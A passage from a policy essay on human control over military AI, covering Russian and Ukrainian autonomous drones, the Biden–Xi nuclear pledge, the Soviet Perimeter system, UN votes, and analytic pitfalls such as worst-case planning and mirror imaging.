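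Lawlessness still bears on control, because bounded delegation requires that somebody answer for the result. An army that doesn't punish pilots for hunting civilians is unlikely to punish a crew whose drone picks the wrong target. Bondar writes that Russia has kept using and revising the V2U despite civilian casualties. If Russian commanders knew that the software confused markets with convoys and kept launching it, they were moving toward abandonment as defined earlier. If they wanted the markets hit, they were in control and committing a crime. Wreckage can't show which explanation is true, but a complaint from a Russian unit about its drones' mistakes might.

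### Ukraine's interests and its own autonomous drones

Almost everything public about these drones comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to make them sound advanced. HUR publishes its findings on its War&Sanctions portal, which lists the foreign parts in Russian weapons and so supports the case for stricter export controls. That case is stronger if American chips help a drone choose whom to kill than if they only help it navigate. Ukraine also needs air defenses and money for its own AI drones, and evidence of a Russian lead would help it argue for both.

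There are also fewer independent sources than there appear to be. Beskrestnov is the source of the photos of the Shahed with the Jetson, the report of the attack on Velykyi Burluk, and the estimate of 30 to 50 V2Us a day. The American organizations that repeat his findings add analysis but no first-hand evidence.

But Ukrainian specialists don't call every Russian drone autonomous. Those who spoke to Bondar doubted that the Lancet had hit the sea drone by itself. Others took apart the Orion, a large Russian drone whose maker had advertised AI features, and found none of the advanced computing that onboard AI would need. None of the Ukrainian military members Bondar asked could confirm that Russia had used the coordinated swarms the same company had promoted. People who were simply inflating the threat would have answered differently in all three cases. Together with Nvidia's confirmation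 and the reporters' look at the debris, these answers make it credible that Russia has used drones that choose at least their final aim point with nobody able to intervene, and it probably has. The accounts of what the drones "decided" deserve more caution.

Ukraine has been doing much the same. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's systems were partially autonomous and that human oversight was still critical in decisions to engage. But that May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, announced a "mother drone" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometers and find and strike targets autonomously. Later, as defense minister, he told the Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from attacks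 in those tests had been reported by August 2026. Firstpost cites a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones coordinated with one another on when to strike a Russian position.

In a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). As a developer, Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in such a story. If the account is true, Ukraine let machines select and kill people two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

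Ukraine officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Mako adds in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with Kramer's report that both armies were already using AI for the last stretch of an attack. The ban may be narrower than it sounds, or units may ignore it. If Russia's policy and practice differed in this way, observers would quickly treat the difference as evidence of bad faith.

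The evidence about the two countries differs in quality. Most of what is known about Ukraine's autonomous drones comes from officials and developers who are proud of them, and developers can exaggerate how well their weapons work, as the Blowfish brochure showed. Information about Russia's autonomous drones comes from enemies who took them apart. Still, there is no strong public evidence that Russia has gone further than Ukraine in letting machines choose targets. Meduza reports Nadibaidze's view that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat.

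This supports Emil Michael's remark that both sides were starting to use AI to keep drones hunting after they lost contact, though he gave no examples. It gives much less support to the idea that authoritarian governments are especially drawn to such weapons, because Ukraine, a democracy, and Russia, an autocracy, faced the same jamming on the same front and began testing similar drones within about a year of each other. The reported targets differ more than the technology does. Ukraine's were soldiers and military positions, while Russia's included gas stations.

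## Checking human control over nuclear weapons in China and Russia

The drones that Ukraine has recovered are not evidence of who would launch a Russian nuclear missile. Armies let drones choose targets because jamming cuts the radio link, or because they have more drones than pilots. Neither reason applies to a nuclear launch. Nuclear powers spend heavily on communication links that should survive an attack, and leaders hope never to order a launch. An army can also learn from a drone that hits the wrong truck, but a government that fired a ballistic missile by mistake could not recall it and might not survive the retaliation.

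Leaders also have personal reasons to keep this decision to themselves. A ruler who fears a coup doesn't want a colonel, or software that a colonel could tamper with, to be able to start a nuclear war. But he may also fear dying in a surprise attack before he can give an order, which is a reason to want a system that retaliates without him. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons must always fire when the leader orders it and never fire otherwise.

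### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point, so the evidence for the pledge comes from both governments.

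The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) quotes Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the two countries had never made this statement before. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that he also said the agreement did not come from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Sullivan had diplomatic reasons to be reassuring, but he would be unlikely to have volunteered that remark if the White House had evidence that China was about to hand over control.

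The pledge is a single sentence. It defines neither "control" nor "decision", provides for no inspections and has no legal force. It also covers only one stage of a longer process:

| Stage | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether a heat source is a missile launch | No |
| Assessment | Estimate how many missiles are coming, and at what | No |
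| Planning | Rank the possible responses | No |
| Decision | Order a launch or hold back | Yes |
| Execution | Send the order and assign targets to missiles | Not explicitly |

*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, also distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Other descriptions make the pledge sound broader. Shanahan (2025), for example, cites it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. That consensus may exist, but the two presidents did not mention execution.

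The early stages matter because a leader can make the decision himself and still be acting on a machine's mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. If he had passed on the warning and Soviet leaders had fired, humans would still have controlled the decision in the sense of the Lima statement.

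Three weeks after the summit, Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argued that managing AI in nuclear command systems takes more than keeping a human in the loop. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) calls on governments to set red lines for how much and what kinds of AI they build into these systems.

The United States agreed to less with China than it had already declared on its own. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration's policy in late 2024 was that a human should stay in the loop for "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Britain and France use similar wording.

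The omission of warning systems may come to matter more for China. China traditionally kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to absorb an attack before replying, which would give its leaders hours or days to decide. The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA describe work toward an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire before the incoming missiles landed. Its leaders would then have minutes to decide and would depend much more on the software that interpreted the satellite data. Yuan (2026), a policy brief, describes a Chinese debate about the benefits and risks of using AI in nuclear forces. The Lima statement would allow both China and the United States to use AI for warning.

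### What the two governments have said since

Xi told Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. If software raised a false alarm, a working line between the two militaries might help more than another declaration. It is unclear whether the AI channel covers nuclear forces.

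The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement to CNBC the next day. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a truck as a target, while the other two probably wouldn't. All three cover a nuclear launch. But involvement is weaker than control, since a soldier who turns a key on a computer's instruction is involved without being in control.

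China's account doesn't confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and mentions neither weapons nor an agreement about them. Official summaries are selective, so Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But unlike in 2024, the Chinese and American accounts don't match, so for now the Shenzhen agreement is known only from the American account of what Xi accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

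Bessent's account is also hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, in which he accused unnamed competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Five months later, his administration presented China's agreement on human involvement as a major achievement. Trump may have doubted that Xi would keep his word, which would explain the inconsistency, but the agreement would then not be much of an achievement.

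Most proposals for joint limits that go further have come from people who don't speak for either government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. American and Chinese participants wrote about governing military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses.

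At Tsinghua in the summer of 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. He wanted the United States and China to take it up because he thought a global convention was unrealistic for now. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making. A moratorium could cover the warning and planning software that the Lima statement leaves out. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, makes the less ambitious proposal that nuclear powers identify the attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing.

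### How Perimeter works

Russia inherited a system that many people believe would launch its missiles automatically. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985 because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered a reply. The best-known accounts are David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and Nicholas Thompson's article in Wired, both from 2009. They describe roughly this sequence:

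1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further sign of attack appears for some time, it shuts down, because somebody is presumably alive to give orders.
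4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to launch, command missiles take off and radio the firing order to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

On this account, leaders decide in advance that the system may operate, and the crew decides whether to fire. The system automates the checks before the crew's decision and the transmission of the order after it. This is an extreme kind of delegation, but the decision passes to officers, possibly quite junior ones, rather than to a computer.

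The nickname "Dead Hand" is one reason people think the Soviet system is fully automatic. Another is that, according to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version, which later writers have confused with the one the Soviet Union built. Russian politicians also find the system's frightening reputation useful. Former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand in July 2025 during a quarrel with Trump.

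The evidence for the crew is decent but not conclusive. Hoffman and Thompson both relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, so they are not fully independent sources. Former Soviet officials gave the American researcher John Hines conflicting accounts in the early 1990s. One described a trigger that needed no human, while another said the military leadership had rejected such a design.

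Sources agree more closely that Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Neither man established whether a crew still makes the final decision or whether the improvements included AI.

A promise about AI might not cover Perimeter, because the 1985 system followed fixed rules and specialists usually reserve "AI" in nuclear command for software trained on data. If Russia removed the bunker crew and let the old sensors trigger the launch, it would abandon human control without using AI.

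### Russia's missing pledge and the UN votes

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had promised to leave nuclear decisions to humans and would welcome similar statements from China and Russia (Fox News, *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*). China made one that November. Russia doesn't appear to have done so by the end of 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 1 December 2025, notes the declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain, and urges others to follow. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the resolution leaves out, and it would probably have mentioned a Russian pledge if there had been one. The resolution is too early to show whether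 Russia made one in 2026.

Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The provision contains no commitment about AI. It is also hard to reconcile with Perimeter, unless a president who switches the system on is considered to have already made that decision.

The Assembly voted on two relevant resolutions in December 2025:

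| Resolution | China | Russia | United States | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Abstained | Against | Against | 118, 9, 44 |
| AI in the military domain generally | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against | 167, 5, 5 |

In the first resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI in it, which was much more than Biden and Xi had affirmed. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Russia called the discussion premature because the nuclear powers had not yet held it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar to the other nuclear powers', but it abstained rather than voting against the resolution.

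The United Nations record of the second vote lists Burundi, Israel and North Korea as the other opponents. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but this time its delegation warned of a global regime to impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

A vote against the nuclear resolution is poor evidence that a state plans to let machines launch its missiles. Britain and France voted against it even though its preamble cites their promise of human control. Russia's vote against it looks worse only because Russia has made no similar promise. China's abstention is what we would expect from a government that wants a human to make the launch decision but also wants AI in its warning systems.

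### What outsiders could check

Foreign governments might not be able to tell, before a war, whether a Chinese or Russian command system needs a person's approval to launch nuclear weapons. They can photograph silos and radars, but the photographs don't show who must approve a launch. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. While it was working, inspectors counted missiles and warheads but did not read command software. China has never accepted comparable inspections.

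Outsiders can therefore verify that China made a declaration and that Russia has a doctrine naming its president, but they can only infer whether either government does what it says. The inference is stronger than usual because a leader who broke this promise would be giving up power that he has strong reason to guard. No public evidence shows that China or Russia has handed the launch decision to AI, but secrecy would hide most such evidence, and Perimeter suggests that a leader who fears being killed before he can order a launch may delegate more than his doctrine states.

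The most detailed evidence about Perimeter came from a retired officer after the Soviet Union collapsed. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out autonomous launch decisions and explain how they apply those policies. If Russia published a rule on who staffs Perimeter's bunker, or China published one on who must confirm a warning before it reaches Xi, it would still be only a declaration, but one specific enough for a defector, a leaked manual or a future inspector to contradict.

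## Testing the assessment for worst-case planning and mirror imaging

If an American planner can't find out whether a crew still sits in Perimeter's bunker, it is prudent to prepare for a system that could launch by itself. Preparing needlessly would waste some money, while failing to prepare could lead to the loss of a city. This is worst-case planning, and like buying fire insurance, it doesn't require thinking that the worst case is likely.

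Worst-case planning is most reasonable when the possible loss is large, protection is fairly cheap but slow to build, and the rival's intentions are hard to discover or could change quickly. Military AI meets most of these conditions. Xi could change the PLA's rules on approving strikes in an afternoon, while American bases would need much longer to get new defenses against swarms. The Pentagon would be negligent if it prepared only for what China and Russia say they will do. But planning for the worst case isn't evidence that it is happening, and some ways of preparing for it do more harm than the risk itself.

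### Preparing for a 10 percent chance

Suppose a defense ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will abandon human control over its attack drones. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the rival does so and the ministry is unprepared, the ministry will suffer a loss of 100, in whatever units it uses to add up deaths, equipment and lost ground. Its expected loss if it is unprepared is therefore 0.10 × 100, or 10.

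The ministry could buy interceptors and jammers. If they cost 5 and prevent the whole loss of 10, they are worth buying. It could instead drop the limits on its own drones so that they react as fast as the rival's. Even if this also prevented the whole loss, the drones would sometimes kill civilians or the ministry's own soldiers, and allies might refuse to fight beside them. If those harms came to 15, dropping the limits would do more harm than it prevented.

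A measure that prevents the whole loss is worth taking if the probability is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss. The interceptors are worth it above 5 percent, but dropping the limits is worth it only above 15 percent. An official therefore needs the rival to look more dangerous to justify dropping the limits than to justify the interceptors. When an official argues for dropping the limits, that is a good reason to ask where the probability came from, though it doesn't mean the official is dishonest.

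The ministry should also compare the two measures. If the interceptors prevent the whole loss for 5, it makes no sense to pay 15 for the same protection, even if the rival is certain to abandon control. Proof that China had abandoned human control would be a strong argument for better defenses, but not by itself an argument for copying China.

Real interceptors miss, of course. If they prevent only 60 of the 100, the total cost of each option is its price plus the expected loss that remains:

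| Option | If the chance is 10 percent | If the chance is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Buy interceptors that prevent 60 of the 100 | 9 | 17 |
| Drop the limits, if this prevents the whole loss | 15 | 15 |
| Drop the limits, if this prevents 60 of the 100 | 19 | 27 |

It's hard to see how dropping the limits could prevent the whole loss, because freeing one's own drones to attack doesn't stop the rival's drones from hitting a barracks. If it did, it would be the cheapest option once the chance passed 25 percent. The last row is probably more realistic, and there dropping the limits costs 10 more than the interceptors at any probability.

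None of these choices is a reason for the ministry to raise its estimate. It should still put the chance at 10 percent the day after it buys the interceptors. But dropping its own limits may provoke the rival into doing the same. If that raised the chance to 30 percent, the ministry would face a total cost of 27, compared with 10 if it had done nothing. Its officials might then point to the rival's drones as proof that they had been right.

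Some defenses have to fire before a person can approve the shot, as in Michael's two scenarios, and the Pentagon's directive already allows this under supervision. The need for such defenses isn't a reason to remove the limits on weapons that go out to attack.

Worst-case assumptions can also compound without anyone noticing. Suppose abandoning human control requires that a rival's swarm works under jamming, its leaders let the swarm choose targets, and its commanders launch it without limits. If each condition has an independent 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If three analysts each assess one condition and assume the worst to be safe, their combined report will treat a one-in-eight possibility as a certainty.

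### How the missile gap became a fact

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that it would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. American intelligence had been estimating the size of the Soviet force throughout:

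| Date of the estimate | What it said about Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | The Soviet Union could have 500 ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | It would probably have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | It had 10 to 25 launchers |
| A later estimate | It had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers, at one complex |

The first three figures appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains Howard Stoertz's 1968 review for the agency. The last comes from an estimate the U.S. State Department published. Since only the first-generation missile was ready in 1961, four is probably close to the true number of launchers that year, not counting any at the test range.

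Between 1957 and February 1960, the analysts lowered their missile estimate but changed it from what the Soviet Union could have to what it probably would have. They still had very little evidence that it was deploying the missiles when they made this stronger claim.

They did have good evidence about capability, because they monitored the test launches and had photographs of the test range. But they couldn't search the vast areas where the Soviets might be deploying missiles, so they concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove there was none. That was sound reasoning about a very secretive country, but it didn't tell them how many missiles to expect. They based their estimate on what the Soviets could build and how valuable ICBMs would be to Soviet strategy, and so they expected a large, steady buildup.

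Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, explained the pressure in a draft briefing note of February 1961. He wrote that the evidence on Soviet ICBM production and deployment was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". The analysts could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon, but the ICBM mattered too much for them to give no figure. Readers who didn't know this could easily take the figures as a sign that the evidence was good.

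Contrary evidence had little effect at first. According to a declassified U.S. Defense Department account, a group of specialists reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The group's chairman briefed Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. Yet Stoertz found that the estimate for mid-1961 was substantially unchanged when Americans voted that November.

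New intelligence settled the matter in 1961. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961), explained that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Watching test launches could not have revealed that decision. The estimate also noted that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great ICBM strength. The intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Force, which was building America's own ICBMs, still dissented and put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50.

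A PLA swarm display, like a Soviet test launch, is evidence that the equipment works, at least in a demonstration, but the more important decision about what officers may do with it is hidden. American claims about rivals and AI also vary as the missile estimates did, from what China "could" do in SecurityWeek's paraphrase to what unnamed competitors had "already" been doing in Trump's memorandum. A change from "could" to "are" should follow new evidence, but Michael, Coffman and Trump cited none in public.

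The alarm over the missile gap was partly justified, though. American intelligence later put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, so the large force did arrive, about three years late. A planner who began protecting American bombers and missiles in 1958 was acting sensibly. The mistake was to tell the public and Congress that the Soviet Union was about to gain a lead that it had decided not to pursue.

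### Assuming that a rival thinks as you do

The missile analysts had to guess how much Soviet leaders would value a large force. An easy way to guess is to ask what one would want in their place. Heuer warns against this habit, which he calls mirror imaging, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), whose chapters he first wrote as articles for CIA analysts. He defines it as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will probably act as the United States would in similar circumstances.

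In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy it could effectively use a nuclear weapon against. According to Heuer, those who knew least about the country were especially likely to reason this way. South Africa later built nuclear weapons. American intelligence also failed to predict India's nuclear tests, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

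In these two cases mirror imaging made a country look less dangerous than it was. With military AI it could make China look either less or more dangerous than it is. An American who trusts experienced officers more than software may assume that Chinese generals do too, while one who would automate a 90-second decision may assume that they would as well. Correcting for mirror imaging therefore means finding out what Chinese officials want and believe, which could leave an analyst more worried about China or less.

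It is reasonable to infer that a rival faces the same physical problems as one's own side. Jamming cuts a Russian drone's radio link just as it cuts a Ukrainian one, and 90 seconds is as little time for Beijing as for Washington. It is risky to assume that the rival will choose the same solution. A missile that arrives in minutes threatens any country's nuclear forces, yet China traditionally planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

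Heuer accepts that analysts may have to rely on mirror imaging when they can't find out how the other side thinks, but he says they should never have much confidence in the result. Analysts of China have a fairly weak excuse for it, because Chinese officers have published thousands of articles on AI and command. Analysts of Russia have a somewhat better one, because Russia's published policy reveals less about what its commanders want from AI.

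Heuer also recommends imagining that a perfectly reliable source, such as a crystal ball, has told you that one of your assumptions is wrong, and then explaining how that could be. An analyst who assumes that the speed of war will force China to automate might imagine learning that in 2035 a PLA officer still approves every strike on people. Perhaps the software stayed unreliable, or an accident in an exercise killed Chinese soldiers, or the party wouldn't accept weapons it couldn't stop. Since plausible explanations are so easy to find, the analyst shouldn't treat the assumption as safe.

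Another of his techniques is to assume that an event has happened and work backwards. If China had abandoned human control by 2035, the PLA would probably have rewritten its firing rules a year or two earlier. Before that, units would have trained with nobody approving the shots or setting tight limits, and industry would have delivered weapons designed to work that way. This exercise gives analysts specific things to look for now, but it doesn't make abandonment any more likely.

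### The program the United States had closed

Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years in front of American and foreign reporters. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own program and use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. In April 1972 it signed the treaty banning such weapons, which it was already violating.

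*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) attributes the Soviet decision partly to distrust. When Soviet officials visited the former American facilities in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had all been told at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do so too. The usual story was that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies.

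The Soviet Union was doing much the same thing itself, running a large part of its program through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise but reported to the military. People who hide weapons research behind a civilian front may find it easy to believe that their rivals do too, though no available document shows that Soviet officials reasoned this way.

Zilinskas uses the term "mirror imaging" for a more specific mistake. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on weapons that would exploit genetic differences between ethnic groups. Such an article would almost always have had official approval in the Soviet Union, so Soviet officers probably thought this one did too. Readers of military writing on AI can make the same mistake. A Chinese analyst might take an American major's essay on robot armies as a statement of Pentagon policy, and an American used to officers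 who argue freely in print might underestimate how closely editors check *PLA Daily*.

Mirror imaging only partly explains the false belief. The United States had encouraged it with a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Senior intelligence officials in Moscow probably knew the belief was false. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program and wanted to keep it, probably used the supposed American threat to persuade doubters. Leading biologists who wanted modern laboratories also found it useful to warn of American weapons.

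The false belief appears to have led Soviet officials at least to increase their production of anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). That article and the FAS summary both describe a book that Zilinskas co-wrote, so the three sources count as roughly one. The Russian archives that could confirm or correct them are closed.

If American officials sincerely but wrongly believed that China was removing human control from its weapons, they could make a mistake like the Soviet one. People who wanted fewer limits on military AI for other reasons would have an incentive to encourage that belief. A claim about a rival deserves an extra check when it supports something the speaker already wants, such as a larger budget or a contract without restrictions.

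But the Soviet case also shows the danger of trusting promises too readily. An American who assumed in 1972 that Moscow would end its offensive program because Washington had ended its own would have been badly wrong. Russia's current leaders still deny that the Soviet program ever existed. That is a reason to give less weight to Russia's assurances about human control, especially in areas that outsiders can't inspect, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to China's.

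### Reasoning from the type of regime

Robert Work's argument about authoritarian regimes avoids mirror imaging, but assuming a rival is different can be as careless as assuming it is the same. His argument depends on whether the supposed difference is real and would have the predicted effect.

Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, gives a more careful version of the argument in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). She writes that the PLA's senior officers are reluctant to delegate, and that new information technology has made them more inclined to micromanage. In a practice known as "skip-echelon command", they bypass the levels below them and direct individual units or even weapons, which Kania says can be a symptom of distrust. She therefore raises the possibility that AI could appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel problems, and that in the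 long term its leaders might rely on AI more than on human judgment.

Her evidence about command is specific to China, which makes it much better than a generalization about autocracies. But in skip-echelon command, a senior officer takes decisions from a junior one. A general who uses a video link to overrule a captain will probably want drones that send their video to him. A drone that picks its own targets would take that decision away from him. Distrust of subordinates is therefore a good reason to want more sensors, more links and more software at headquarters, but a much weaker reason to want weapons that act alone.

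Instead of the captain, the general would also have to trust the engineers who train the drone's software, the company that supplies it, the technician who updates it, and whoever loads the list of targets. Any of them could make a mistake or betray him. He can question the captain, watch him for signs of disloyalty and threaten him with prison, but none of this works on software. One disloyal programmer might affect thousands of drones at once, while a disloyal captain controls only his own unit.

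Machines do appeal to an autocrat, because a drone won't defect, join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. If jamming cuts the link to headquarters, a general has to leave the decision to a captain or a machine, and he may well prefer the machine. Distrust is therefore a reason both for and against giving machines more autonomy.

The historical record doesn't clearly support Work's forecast either. He relied on one Soviet design for an automated system, but Soviet leaders apparently rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter. They distrusted their subordinates and feared a surprise attack, so Work's theory should have applied to them especially well. The evidence about Perimeter comes from only a few people, but it is at least as relevant as the design Work cited.

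Democracies also have their own reasons to automate, such as voters who don't want soldiers to die. Israel developed the Harpy, and the United States has the Phalanx and Aegis air defense systems, which can automate parts of targeting. If both kinds of government have strong motives to automate, the type of government is a weak predictor of which will go further.

Some of Kania's evidence also has an American origin. She notes that the PLA's early thinking about AI drew on close study of the Third Offset, the strategy that Work was promoting when he made his forecast. Chinese officers also analyzed Deep Green, an American research program meant to help commanders compare options during a battle. An American reading what Chinese officers write about command at machine speed may partly be reading a response to American plans. Such writing is therefore weak evidence that authoritarian governments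 come to these ambitions on their own.

Kania also suggests that keeping a person in the loop might become a liability if combat becomes too fast for human minds, a battlefield "singularity" that some Chinese writers expect. That may be right, but it would be just as true for an American commander, so the argument doesn't depend on authoritarianism.

### Turning the evidence around

Heuer describes a CIA office that sent each research report to three analysts who worked on other countries or issues, because close colleagues tend to share the author's assumptions. A quicker check is to put the United States in place of China or Russia and ask whether the same evidence would support the same conclusion. This *reversal test* is particularly useful because the people who assess China and Russia often work for, or sympathize with, a military that is doing similar things.

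Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, provide much of the material for such a test. They compared what China, Russia and the United States were building with what their diplomats said in Geneva, and at least one of the five authors had watched the Chinese delegation there. They found important differences between the three positions but concluded that all three states were developing such weapons and that none supported meaningful international regulation. The reversal test gives mixed results when applied to their findings:

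| Finding about a rival | American counterpart | Does the finding point to abandonment by the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| China has displayed robots with machine guns and makes attack drones that can reportedly identify and locate targets | The United States spent more than any other country on related technology | No, because both facts concern capability |
| Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control | American diplomats say no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation | No, because both want flexibility |
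| China has published no law or other measure against developing autonomous weapons | The American directive doesn't forbid them either | No, but the United States has published how it reviews them |
| Russia promises to obey the law of war and breaks it repeatedly in Ukraine | The study reports nothing comparable about the United States | No, but it is a good reason to discount Russia's promises |

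The last two rows are important because the reversal test can also reveal real differences. The test is meant to catch conclusions that depend only on whose weapon it is, and it doesn't require believing that the three governments are equally open or law-abiding.

The same test is useful for individual incidents. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Many news outlets described this as the first use of autonomous weapons in battle, although the manufacturer said the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Bode and colleagues write that it is difficult to verify which mode the drones were in. It would be odd to conclude from such a report that NATO was abandoning human control because Turkey is a member. An equally uncertain report about a Chinese-made drone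 shouldn't lead to a stronger conclusion about China.

The lack of any public sign that China is abandoning human control is less reassuring than it would be in America's case. American senators write public letters about the Pentagon's rules, auditors count its empty posts, and companies sue it, so if the Pentagon secretly stopped setting limits on its weapons, there is a fair chance that somebody would reveal it. A Chinese officer who revealed such a thing would be taking an enormous risk. This is a reason to be less certain about China, but the uncertainty is not evidence that China is abandoning human control.

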